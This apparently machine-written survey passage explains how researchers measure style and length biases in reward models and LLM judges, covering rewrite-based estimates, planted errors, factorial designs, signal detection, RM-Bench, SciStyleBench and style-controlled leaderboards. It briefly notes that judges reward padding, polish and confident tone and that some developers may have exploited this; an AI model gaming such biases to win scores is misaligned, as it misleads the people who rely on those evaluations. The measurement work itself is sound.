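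Reber and colleagues also estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several qualities. They made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity, which should not change the effect of helpfulness. The naive estimate rose, while both rewrite methods gave nearly constant results, and the double rewrite was a little steadier. This is a weaker test, because a method that was always wrong by the same amount would also pass.

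The same methods gave different results for real reward models on IMDB, ELI5 and HelpSteer. RATE found much smaller length effects than the naive estimates, and Reber and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations may have exaggerated the length bias of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The company NCSOFT had built a successor to remove this and other biases. According to RATE, it succeeded, but its model also gave answers lower scores for complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and no complexity penalty.

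### When the two rewrites make different mistakes

Off-target changes may depend on the direction of the rewrite. Let u be the average boost they give when the rewriter adds the feature, and v the average boost when it removes the feature. Each double-rewrite comparison is between a text that has just gained the feature and one that has just lost it, so the result is τ + u − v whether or not the original had the feature. Using more answers or balancing the two groups doesn't remove the error, u − v.

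One of Reber and colleagues' full examples, an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching, shows how this can happen. The original scored 0.11335, the longer rewrite 0.12670 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.13770. The estimated effect of length on the score is therefore +0.013 with the single rewrite and −0.011 with the double rewrite. But the original contained a leftover link marker, which GPT-4o kept when it lengthened the text and dropped when it shortened it. Some of the apparent penalty for length may be a penalty for the marker. This could happen often, since clutter is an obvious thing to cut when shortening a text.

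A rewriter may also remove a feature less readily than it adds one. Reber and colleagues found that models with safety training do not readily make an answer less helpful. In their HelpSteer examples, an answer about Jesus and a woman at a well has the same score, 0.15391, in all three versions, presumably because GPT-4o did not change it. Unchanged answers add zeros to the average effect and so make any real effect look smaller.

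The second rewrite may also add something that the first did not, such as extra polish. If this addition is worth c points, those points go to the version with the feature when the original had it, and to the version without the feature when the original lacked it. The ATT is then too high by c and the ATU too low by c, so the errors cancel in the ATE if the groups are equally large. A large gap between the ATT and the ATU may therefore be partly an artefact of the second rewrite.

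Studies of repeated paraphrasing give mixed evidence on this. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most models' paraphrases became less similar to the original at the first step and then changed little. By contrast, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that wording and meaning deteriorated rapidly when models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, and fastest when three different models took part. Those chains ran for 100 steps or more, while RATE needs only two. Still, the faster deterioration with different models is another reason to use the same model for both rewrites.

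*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one off-target change, the loss or gain of certainty. When models paraphrased scientific findings, most of the shifts in certainty came with the first paraphrase. If the same is true of RATE, both rewrites will be overconfident to a similar degree, and the bias will largely cancel. But the shifts built up in sentences from radiology reports, where Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A judge that favours confident prose could then score the second rewrite higher for its confidence alone.

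When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with a shift in certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases also became about equally common. A 40% error rate is bad for someone relying on a single paraphrase, but RATE only requires errors to cancel on average, so the better balance may matter more for RATE than the number of errors. However, these studies test that assumption only indirectly, because they repeated one instruction while RATE alternates between opposite ones.

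### Facts that don't come back

A more serious problem is that the first rewrite can delete facts that the second cannot restore. In one HelpSteer example, a user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s and the original answer lists five. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Told to make that more helpful, it added "Of course!" and said the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but it didn't name any. The three answers scored 0.10166, 0.05869 and 0.06788, in that order. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009, but the double-rewrite estimate measures the effect of some pleasantries. The single-rewrite estimate is surely closer to what most people would mean by helpfulness here.

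Another answer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When told to make this more helpful, it asked the user for more details. The original scored 0.16432, the first rewrite 0.04699 and the second 0.03975, so the double rewrite implies that helpfulness slightly lowers the score. This happened partly because GPT-4o didn't see the user's prompt when it rewrote the answers. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If GPT-4o had seen the request for songs in the earlier example, it could have named five, though possibly not the original ones.

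The same thing can happen with length. Shortening an answer may remove facts, and lengthening it again may add only filler. When GPT-4o lengthened the shortened answer about Digg, it added that moving to another platform had been "quite a journey". For that answer, the effect of length falls from 0.024 with the single rewrite to −0.003 with the double rewrite. The double rewrite may have removed a bias, or it may have led to a comparison between a short text and a padded one, when the original was longer because it contained more information.

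When RATE reports a smaller length effect than the naive method, the naive estimate may include the effects of other features that go with length, or RATE may be measuring the effect of padding. Padding is the right thing to measure when testing whether a reward model scores extra words higher for their own sake, but RATE could greatly understate how much the model rewards fuller answers. Comparing the original with the rewrite of the rewrite claim by claim would help show which effect researchers have measured. They could then report the pairs with missing claims separately. Discarding those pairs would restrict the average to answers that are easy to shorten without losing claims.

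Researchers cannot directly measure the error in a rewrite's score, which is the difference between that score and the score of a perfect rewrite. They have no perfect rewrite to compare against, which is why they need RATE. They can check whether a rewrite of the rewrite gets the same score as the original, but a match is weak evidence that the rewrites are accurate, because a lost fact and a corrected typo can offset each other.

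### Other ways to handle rewriting errors

*RewardExplainer* uses single rewrites, but in both directions. To test whether a feature raises a reward model's score, the method adds it to a low-scoring answer and removes it from a high-scoring one. It accepts the explanation only if the score rises after the addition and falls after the removal. If the feature's effect is τ and tidying adds b points to every rewrite, the addition changes the score by τ + b and the removal changes it by −τ + b. The removal lowers the score only if τ is greater than b, so tidying alone can't make a feature pass, but the test also rejects real effects smaller than b. For the reward model FsfairX, the features proposed by the best version of the explainer passed in both directions 48% of the time, compared with 65% for additions alone and 59% for removals alone.

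Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose comparing the intended edit with a kind of placebo, an ordinary paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. They studied edits to questions put to a language model, but the logic also applies to edits of answers that a judge model reads. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

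The paraphrase has to match the edit in size because larger edits change more of a model's answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. When Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of how gender and style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases. All 5 involved colourful language and the smaller of two models. Asking the same question repeatedly to measure the model's random variation was not an adequate control. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than that variation, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases.

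This method and RATE detect different things. Suppose a judge model reverses 14% of its verdicts after any rewording, in no particular direction. RATE would correctly estimate an average effect of about zero but would miss the instability. The paraphrase comparison would detect it, but a count of changed answers can miss a small, consistent preference. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies, the model's prediction of the person's job changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Yet a regression clearly showed that changing male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. Paraphrases can also accidentally change the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. A feature may therefore have an effect even if changing it alters no more answers than paraphrasing does.

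The harm from off-target changes also depends on what the pairs are used for. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses originals and single rewrites to improve the combined verdict of a panel of judge models. Every judge scores both versions, and the method gives less weight to patterns of scoring that respond strongly to the rewrite. If the rewriter also tidies the text, the method reduces the influence of tidiness on the verdict too, which does little harm. Losing a fact would be much worse, because the method would give less weight to the judges whose scores reflected the loss. Shin and Sala therefore keep only pairs that pass automatic checks for preserved content. Their method did better than existing ways of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets, reducing average error by up to 26.8% on scoring tasks and raising accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on the others.

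## Changing correctness as well as style: planted errors and factorial designs

Researchers test whether an evaluator notices mistakes by planting an error in an answer without changing its presentation. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the flawed answer changes only the word "superposition" to "entanglement". An open reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scored the correct answer 4.48 and the flawed one 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the flawed answer's score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

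The size of a planted error matters, because missing a wrong date is more forgivable than missing a wrong conclusion. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses a language model to damage answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and, like the one Yang and colleagues used, controls for the effect of rewording. Level 2 drops a detail, level 3 swaps a name or date for a plausible wrong one, and level 5 is a fluent, confident answer that is completely false.

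### Wu and Aji's flawed answers

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways: six kinds of answer, each at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The answers were correct, or had one minor factual error, about three minor ones, about three major ones, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors were false facts or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. For the language mistakes, GPT-4 imitated an advanced or an intermediate learner of English. Wu and Aji then read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had left out the mistakes.

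The raters were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings. The Elo system comes from chess and is essentially the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Subtracting each rating from that of the correct 100-word answer gives the cost of each flaw in Elo points:

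| Flaw | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |

Wu and Aji's headline finding, that factual errors lower an answer's rating less than brevity or bad grammar, holds fully only for the crowd workers, whose ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time. The two models penalised bad grammar more than major errors, but brevity less. The experts penalised major errors twice as much as brevity and five times as much as bad grammar, although they penalised several minor errors only about as much as brevity.

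The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain. The instructions to the judge models listed "level of detail" among the criteria, which makes some penalty for brevity reasonable. GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch instead of editing one text. In the published answers about stress, for example, the correct one and the one with major errors give almost entirely different advice, so they differ in more than their accuracy.

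Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, brevity lowered an answer's score by 42 points instead of 386, while major errors lowered it by 406 and bad grammar by 182. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors but gave them too little weight when judging answers overall. The crowd workers did no better with the separate question, giving short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955.

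More recent evidence also suggests that people overlook many planted errors. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people each used one of three versions of an AI interface to judge passages with planted flaws. They detected about half of the flaws whichever version they used.

### A wrong fact or a rude tone

*Style Outweighs Substance* compares how heavily judge models penalize different faults. It first asked four judge models from 2023 and 2024 to rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall preference. Style ratings correlated at 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weak evidence that style determined the verdicts, because models that write well may also be more accurate, and a judge may choose the answer it prefers and then rate the style to match.

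The planted faults are more informative. The researchers put the same fault into every one of a model's answers to a standard benchmark and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact changed | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

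These figures compare faults of different sizes. One changed fact leaves most of a long answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. The answers also came from a model with only 8 billion parameters, so many may have already contained errors, and one more may not have changed the verdict. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o-mini would weigh a rude answer against one that was wrong throughout. Even so, 13% is a small penalty for changes such as turning "always" into "never".

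The judges in both studies are several generations old. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight newer ones and concluded that stronger judges are less biased but still have some bias. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the much stronger MiniMax models still reversed 12% to 15%.

### Crossing correctness with style

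A factorial design tests every combination of two or more features. Suppose a researcher takes some right and some wrong answers, makes a polished version of each, and asks a judge to accept or reject all of them. The judge accepts the following shares:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Polished | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Effect of polish | +10 points | +20 points | −10 points |

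The main effect of a feature is its average effect across the levels of the other feature. Polish adds 10 points for right answers and 20 for wrong ones, so its main effect is 15 points. Correctness adds 50 points for unpolished answers and 40 for polished ones, so its main effect is 45 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of polish, which here is 10 points and narrows the gap between right and wrong answers.

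If the researcher had tested only right answers, the only result would have been the 10-point increase. That result would have been the same whether polish added nothing to the wrong answers, widening the gap to 60 points, or added 60 points, closing the gap. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) uses an uncrossed design of this kind. Judges chose between a plain and a bulleted version of a factual answer, and separately between a factual and a false answer. This design measures the preference for bullets and the accuracy rate, but not whether bullets make a false answer harder to reject.

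The size of an interaction depends on the scale. In the example, polish multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2.25 for right answers (from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1) and by 2.33 for wrong answers (from 3 to 7 to even odds). A logistic regression models the odds, so it would show almost no interaction. Both scales are valid, but anyone who wants to know how many wrong answers will be accepted needs the percentages, which show that 20 more in every hundred are accepted with polish.

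Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. If each of the four groups contained 100 unrelated answers, the standard error would be about 4 points for the main effect of polish and 8 points for the interaction. The 15-point main effect would be hard to attribute to chance, but the 10-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Comparing each answer with its own polished version usually reduces both standard errors, because it cancels out differences in how easy the answers are to judge.

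An average effect near zero can hide a large interaction. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), the AI's confidence had no detectable main effect on people's responses, but its effect depended strongly on the AI's classification.

Factorial experiments can be within-subject, where every evaluator sees every condition, or between-subject, where each evaluator sees only one. Within-subject designs suit judge models because each call can start with no memory of earlier ones. People remember earlier answers, so researchers usually give them a different question each time.

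Some treatments need separate groups of participants. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant's track record affects trust. Because nobody can have two histories with the same assistant, they gave some people an assistant that always argued for the right answer and gave others an assistant that always argued for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Participants without this feedback followed them 38% and 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

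### Detail and confidence in human readers

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, crossed two features of how an AI's responses were presented, detail (low or high) and confidence (low, medium or high), in a within-subject experiment with 304 people in the United States. Low-detail responses gave one fact and one source, and high-detail responses gave at least two of each, plus statistics. Low-confidence responses hedged, high-confidence responses used phrases such as "I can confidently say", and medium-confidence responses did neither.

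Each participant saw every combination twice in a fact-checking task and twice in a task about opinions. They rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading the AI's response. High detail moved beliefs 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. Compared with low confidence, medium confidence moved them 5.8 points further and high confidence 3.4. Participants were also more likely to change sides after detailed responses and after medium-confidence ones, but not after high-confidence ones. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and confidence.

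They call these figures main effects, but their regression also contains interaction terms and uses low detail and low confidence as its baselines. So the 3.7 points are the effect of detail when confidence is low, and the 5.8 points are the effect of medium confidence when detail is low. The averages across all conditions could differ somewhat.

Wu and colleagues made the AI always right in the fact-checking task so that its accuracy wouldn't affect the results. Participants' own accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read the responses. But because no response was wrong, the experiment doesn't show whether people would believe a detailed or confident falsehood just as readily. To test that, the researchers would have needed to cross their six conditions with right and wrong responses, making twelve. "Detail" here also includes extra facts and sources, so it is at least partly substance.

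### Worse judgement or greater leniency

In the worked example, polish raises the acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 50%. Either polish makes the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it makes the judge more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes between these two effects.

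The theory assumes that each answer makes an impression that varies along a single scale of quality. The impressions of wrong answers form a bell curve, and those of right answers form a second curve of the same width, higher up the scale. The judge accepts every answer above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones,

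d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. In the example:

- Plain: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.37 and c = −0.16
- Polished: d′ = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c = −0.64.

(The first d′ is 1.37 before rounding its two parts.) Sensitivity falls by only 0.08, while the criterion drops by nearly half a standard deviation, so the judge mostly became more lenient. If d′ had stayed at 1.37 and only the criterion had moved, the judge would have accepted 91% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates would still have shrunk from 50 points to 42, because the judge was already accepting most of the right answers and had less room to accept more.

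"Leniency" may misdescribe what happens in the judge, because the percentages would be the same whether the judge lowered its standards or polish made every answer look half a standard deviation better. In either case, a stricter threshold for polished answers would largely fix the problem, whereas a large fall in d′ would require a better judge. The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which a single pair of acceptance rates can't test.

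Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this analysis to five recent judge models. The judges checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria and a set of customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one with a planted error, a restaurant that failed exactly one criterion. Chen and colleagues crossed correctness with four conditions for how the assistant described checking its work, from no description to a detailed one in which it also claimed to have verified the criterion that the wrong restaurant failed. They also varied whether labels identified the restaurant that each review described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

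The worry was that an impressive account would lull the judges into missing errors. In fact, they caught almost all the errors and became too strict. These are the averages for the five judges without labels on the reviews:

| Account of checking | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct ones rejected | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 |
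| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 |
| Detailed, with claim to have verified the criterion | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 |

Detailed accounts lowered the judges' accuracy but not their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, as measured by d′. The whole loss came from rejecting correct recommendations more often. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account would be worth having only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

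The effect varied greatly between judges. The share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, and from 22% to 30% and 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Much of the strictness came from the missing labels. In about 60% of false rejections without labels, the judge's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels cut the odds of a false rejection to about a third, but longer accounts still increased false rejections in the three open-weight models.

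The planted errors were easy to catch because evaluators could always see the review that exposed the error. Detection was between 99% and 100%, so d′ had little room to improve, and small differences in the number of missed errors could change it noticeably. Evaluators might still miss an error in a polished account if spotting it takes outside knowledge.

### RM-Bench and the three-by-three comparison

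RM-Bench crosses style with correctness in pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues collected one right and one wrong answer for each of more than 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer is more elaborate in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in hard ones. The best reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones.

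An overall average would hide this pattern, and it can make very different models look alike:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first strongly favours elaborate answers, and the second somewhat favours concise ones, so a chatbot trained with one would probably write quite differently from a chatbot trained with the other.

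By a rough Bradley–Terry estimate, a more elaborate style affected the Skywork reward model's choices about as much as correctness did. Correct responses won 74.7% of comparisons between matching styles, which corresponds to an advantage of 1.08 units of strength. Given that advantage, the hard comparisons imply that the more elaborate style added 1.22 units, and the easy ones imply that it added 1.01.

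Some of that may be a preference for more informative answers. GPT-4o wrote the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and in the general-knowledge prompts it cut the right answers from about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 40, so a hard comparison can set a one-line right answer against a wrong one that contains much more information. Summarising a wrong answer might also remove its planted error. The 2024 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tests a way of removing biases from reward models.

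### SciStyleBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built SciStyleBench to test judges that rate ideas for scientific research. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 prepare 15 variants of each, or 9,000 in all. Three are reference versions: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric. Five change only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Three change the substance, by hollowing the idea out, adding a logical flaw or enriching it. The last four are mixtures, such as a flawed idea in confident language. The judges scored every variant once without any literature, once with a fixed set of papers from the field, and once with papers retrieved for that idea.

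The benchmark has a separate measure for each thing a good judge should do:

- The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how much scores change with style. Lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance scores higher, such as a plain idea against its flawed version.
- The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain language scores higher than a poor one in persuasive language.

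Ji and colleagues report averages of 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554 for four general-purpose judges. Averaging their results over the three settings for each judge gives a more varied picture:

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, was more sensitive to style than the larger Qwen model but much better at recognising substance. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, worsens all three averages.

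A judge can also have a low SBI because it fails to distinguish between ideas. On the fixed set of papers, OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had an SBI of only 0.08, but its SRR and AWR were both zero, apparently because it gave almost every idea the same score. Both the SRR and the AWR count ties as failures, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a judge prefers the worse idea.

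The SBI has a weakness of its own. Its formula starts from the changes relative to the plain version, but the plain version's score cancels, which leaves

SBI = E|J(styled version) − J(paraphrase)|,

where J is the judge's score. Because the differences are absolute, random variation adds to the index instead of averaging out. A judge that gave every text a 6 or a 7 at random would have an SBI of 0.5 without any bias towards a style. Comparing the index with the difference between two scores for the same text would show how much of it is noise.

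The 15 variants don't form a complete factorial design, but they contain smaller ones. The plain, overconfident, flawed and confidently flawed versions of an idea make up a two-by-two design like the worked example. Comparing their average scores would show whether confident language helps a flawed idea more than a sound one. The AWR can't show this because it compares only opposite corners of the table.

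Ji and colleagues also tried to make the judges more robust. Prompting a judge to consider the influence of style before scoring barely helped, with averages of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. A small trained model that described each text's style to the judge and warned it about possible bias made the judges much better at recognising substance, raising the SRR to 0.759 and the AWR to 0.899. They remained almost as sensitive to style, however, with the SBI falling only to 0.501.

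## Adding style terms to models of preference votes

Style control needs no specially prepared answers, because it works on the votes that a leaderboard already has. Li and colleagues introduced it on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the full results. (Arena was then a project of LMSYS, a research organisation.)

### Arena's regression

As in the basic Bradley–Terry model, each AI model has a strength, β. Style control adds a coefficient, γ, for each style feature:

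P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here σ turns a lead into a chance of winning, as before. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one of four features: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates all the βs and γs together. The ranking uses only the βs, so it compares the models as if their answers always matched in length and formatting.

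Li and colleagues measure each difference in proportion to the total:

z = (A − B) / (A + B).

If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, z is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, z is 20/60, or about 0.33, which is 17 times as large. A reader would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer, but they double the length of a very short one. Li and colleagues then rescale each feature to make the coefficients comparable.

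LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Controlling for style also changed the overall ranking considerably:

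| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

All but one of these models started tied for 6th, and the two small "mini" models then fell well behind. Rankings changed similarly on hard prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

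Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has the larger coefficient. The adjustment to a model's score depends on the coefficient and on how far the model's style differs from its opponents'. A small coefficient can therefore matter a lot for a model with unusually plain formatting, especially when many models have nearly equal scores.

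### Tone, emoji and the size of the length effect

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a kind answer about a funeral could still count as positive.

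Length remained dominant, with a coefficient of 0.238. Logistic regression coefficients are changes in log-odds, so each extra unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.238, or about 1.27. If two models are equally strong and their answers match in every other feature, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of the time (1.27/2.27), and an answer two units longer wins 62% of the time. If a model would already win 80% of the time, one extra unit raises this to only about 84%.

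A unit is one standard deviation of the proportional difference in length. If that standard deviation were 0.3, a lead of one unit would mean 65 tokens against 35, or 650 against 350. An answer nearly twice as long might therefore have a 56% chance of winning. This is a modest effect on one vote, but it accumulates for a model that always writes long answers, because one unit is equivalent to about 41 points on the Elo scale.

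The other coefficients were much smaller. The largest was −0.043 for a negative tone, which lowers an even chance of winning by about one percentage point per unit. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, the same as headers, and emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). Even so, the ranking changed noticeably. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

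Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat each of the others. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer, so they may partly reflect models that write positively and also answer questions well. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because of prompts such as "Roast me", where users want to be insulted. The regression's single coefficient for a very negative tone is about zero, but it averages over these prompts and ordinary questions.

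### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues used a similar regression to correct the length bias of AlpacaEval's judge model. They wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, their regression is

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · h_x).

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general quality between the two models.
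- ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ is how strongly length affects the judge.
- h_x is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly each model's results depend on this. Including it makes the other estimates more precise.

The tanh function levels off, so padding an already long answer makes little further difference. Its value is 0.76 when the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 when it is two.

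After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and they average the remaining predictions over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · h_x).

Suppose that, for one instruction, the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is then σ(0.4), or 60%. If the answers were equally long, the length term would be zero and the probability would be σ(−0.4), or 40%. The corrected numbers still behave like win rates, since a model scores 50% against itself and two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

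Arena uses a single length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates its length coefficient, φ, separately for each tested model. Separate estimates allow for extra length helping one model's answers more than another's. They also mean that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be either concise or detailed, as in the experiment where GPT-4 Turbo's win rate nearly tripled:

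| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The overall measure of how much these prompts could change a score fell from 25% to 10%. But the correction had much less effect on the last two models in the table. Claude 2.1's gap shrank only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be justified if the detailed answers were more informative, but the regression may also have removed too little of the length effect.

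The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, gained 20 places. The models that fell the most were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that some developers had exploited the judge's preference for length.

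The comparison used Arena's ordinary ranking, which came from voters who also tended to prefer longer answers. Closer agreement with that ranking is evidence that the corrected judge ranks models more like people do, but not that either ranking is free of length bias.

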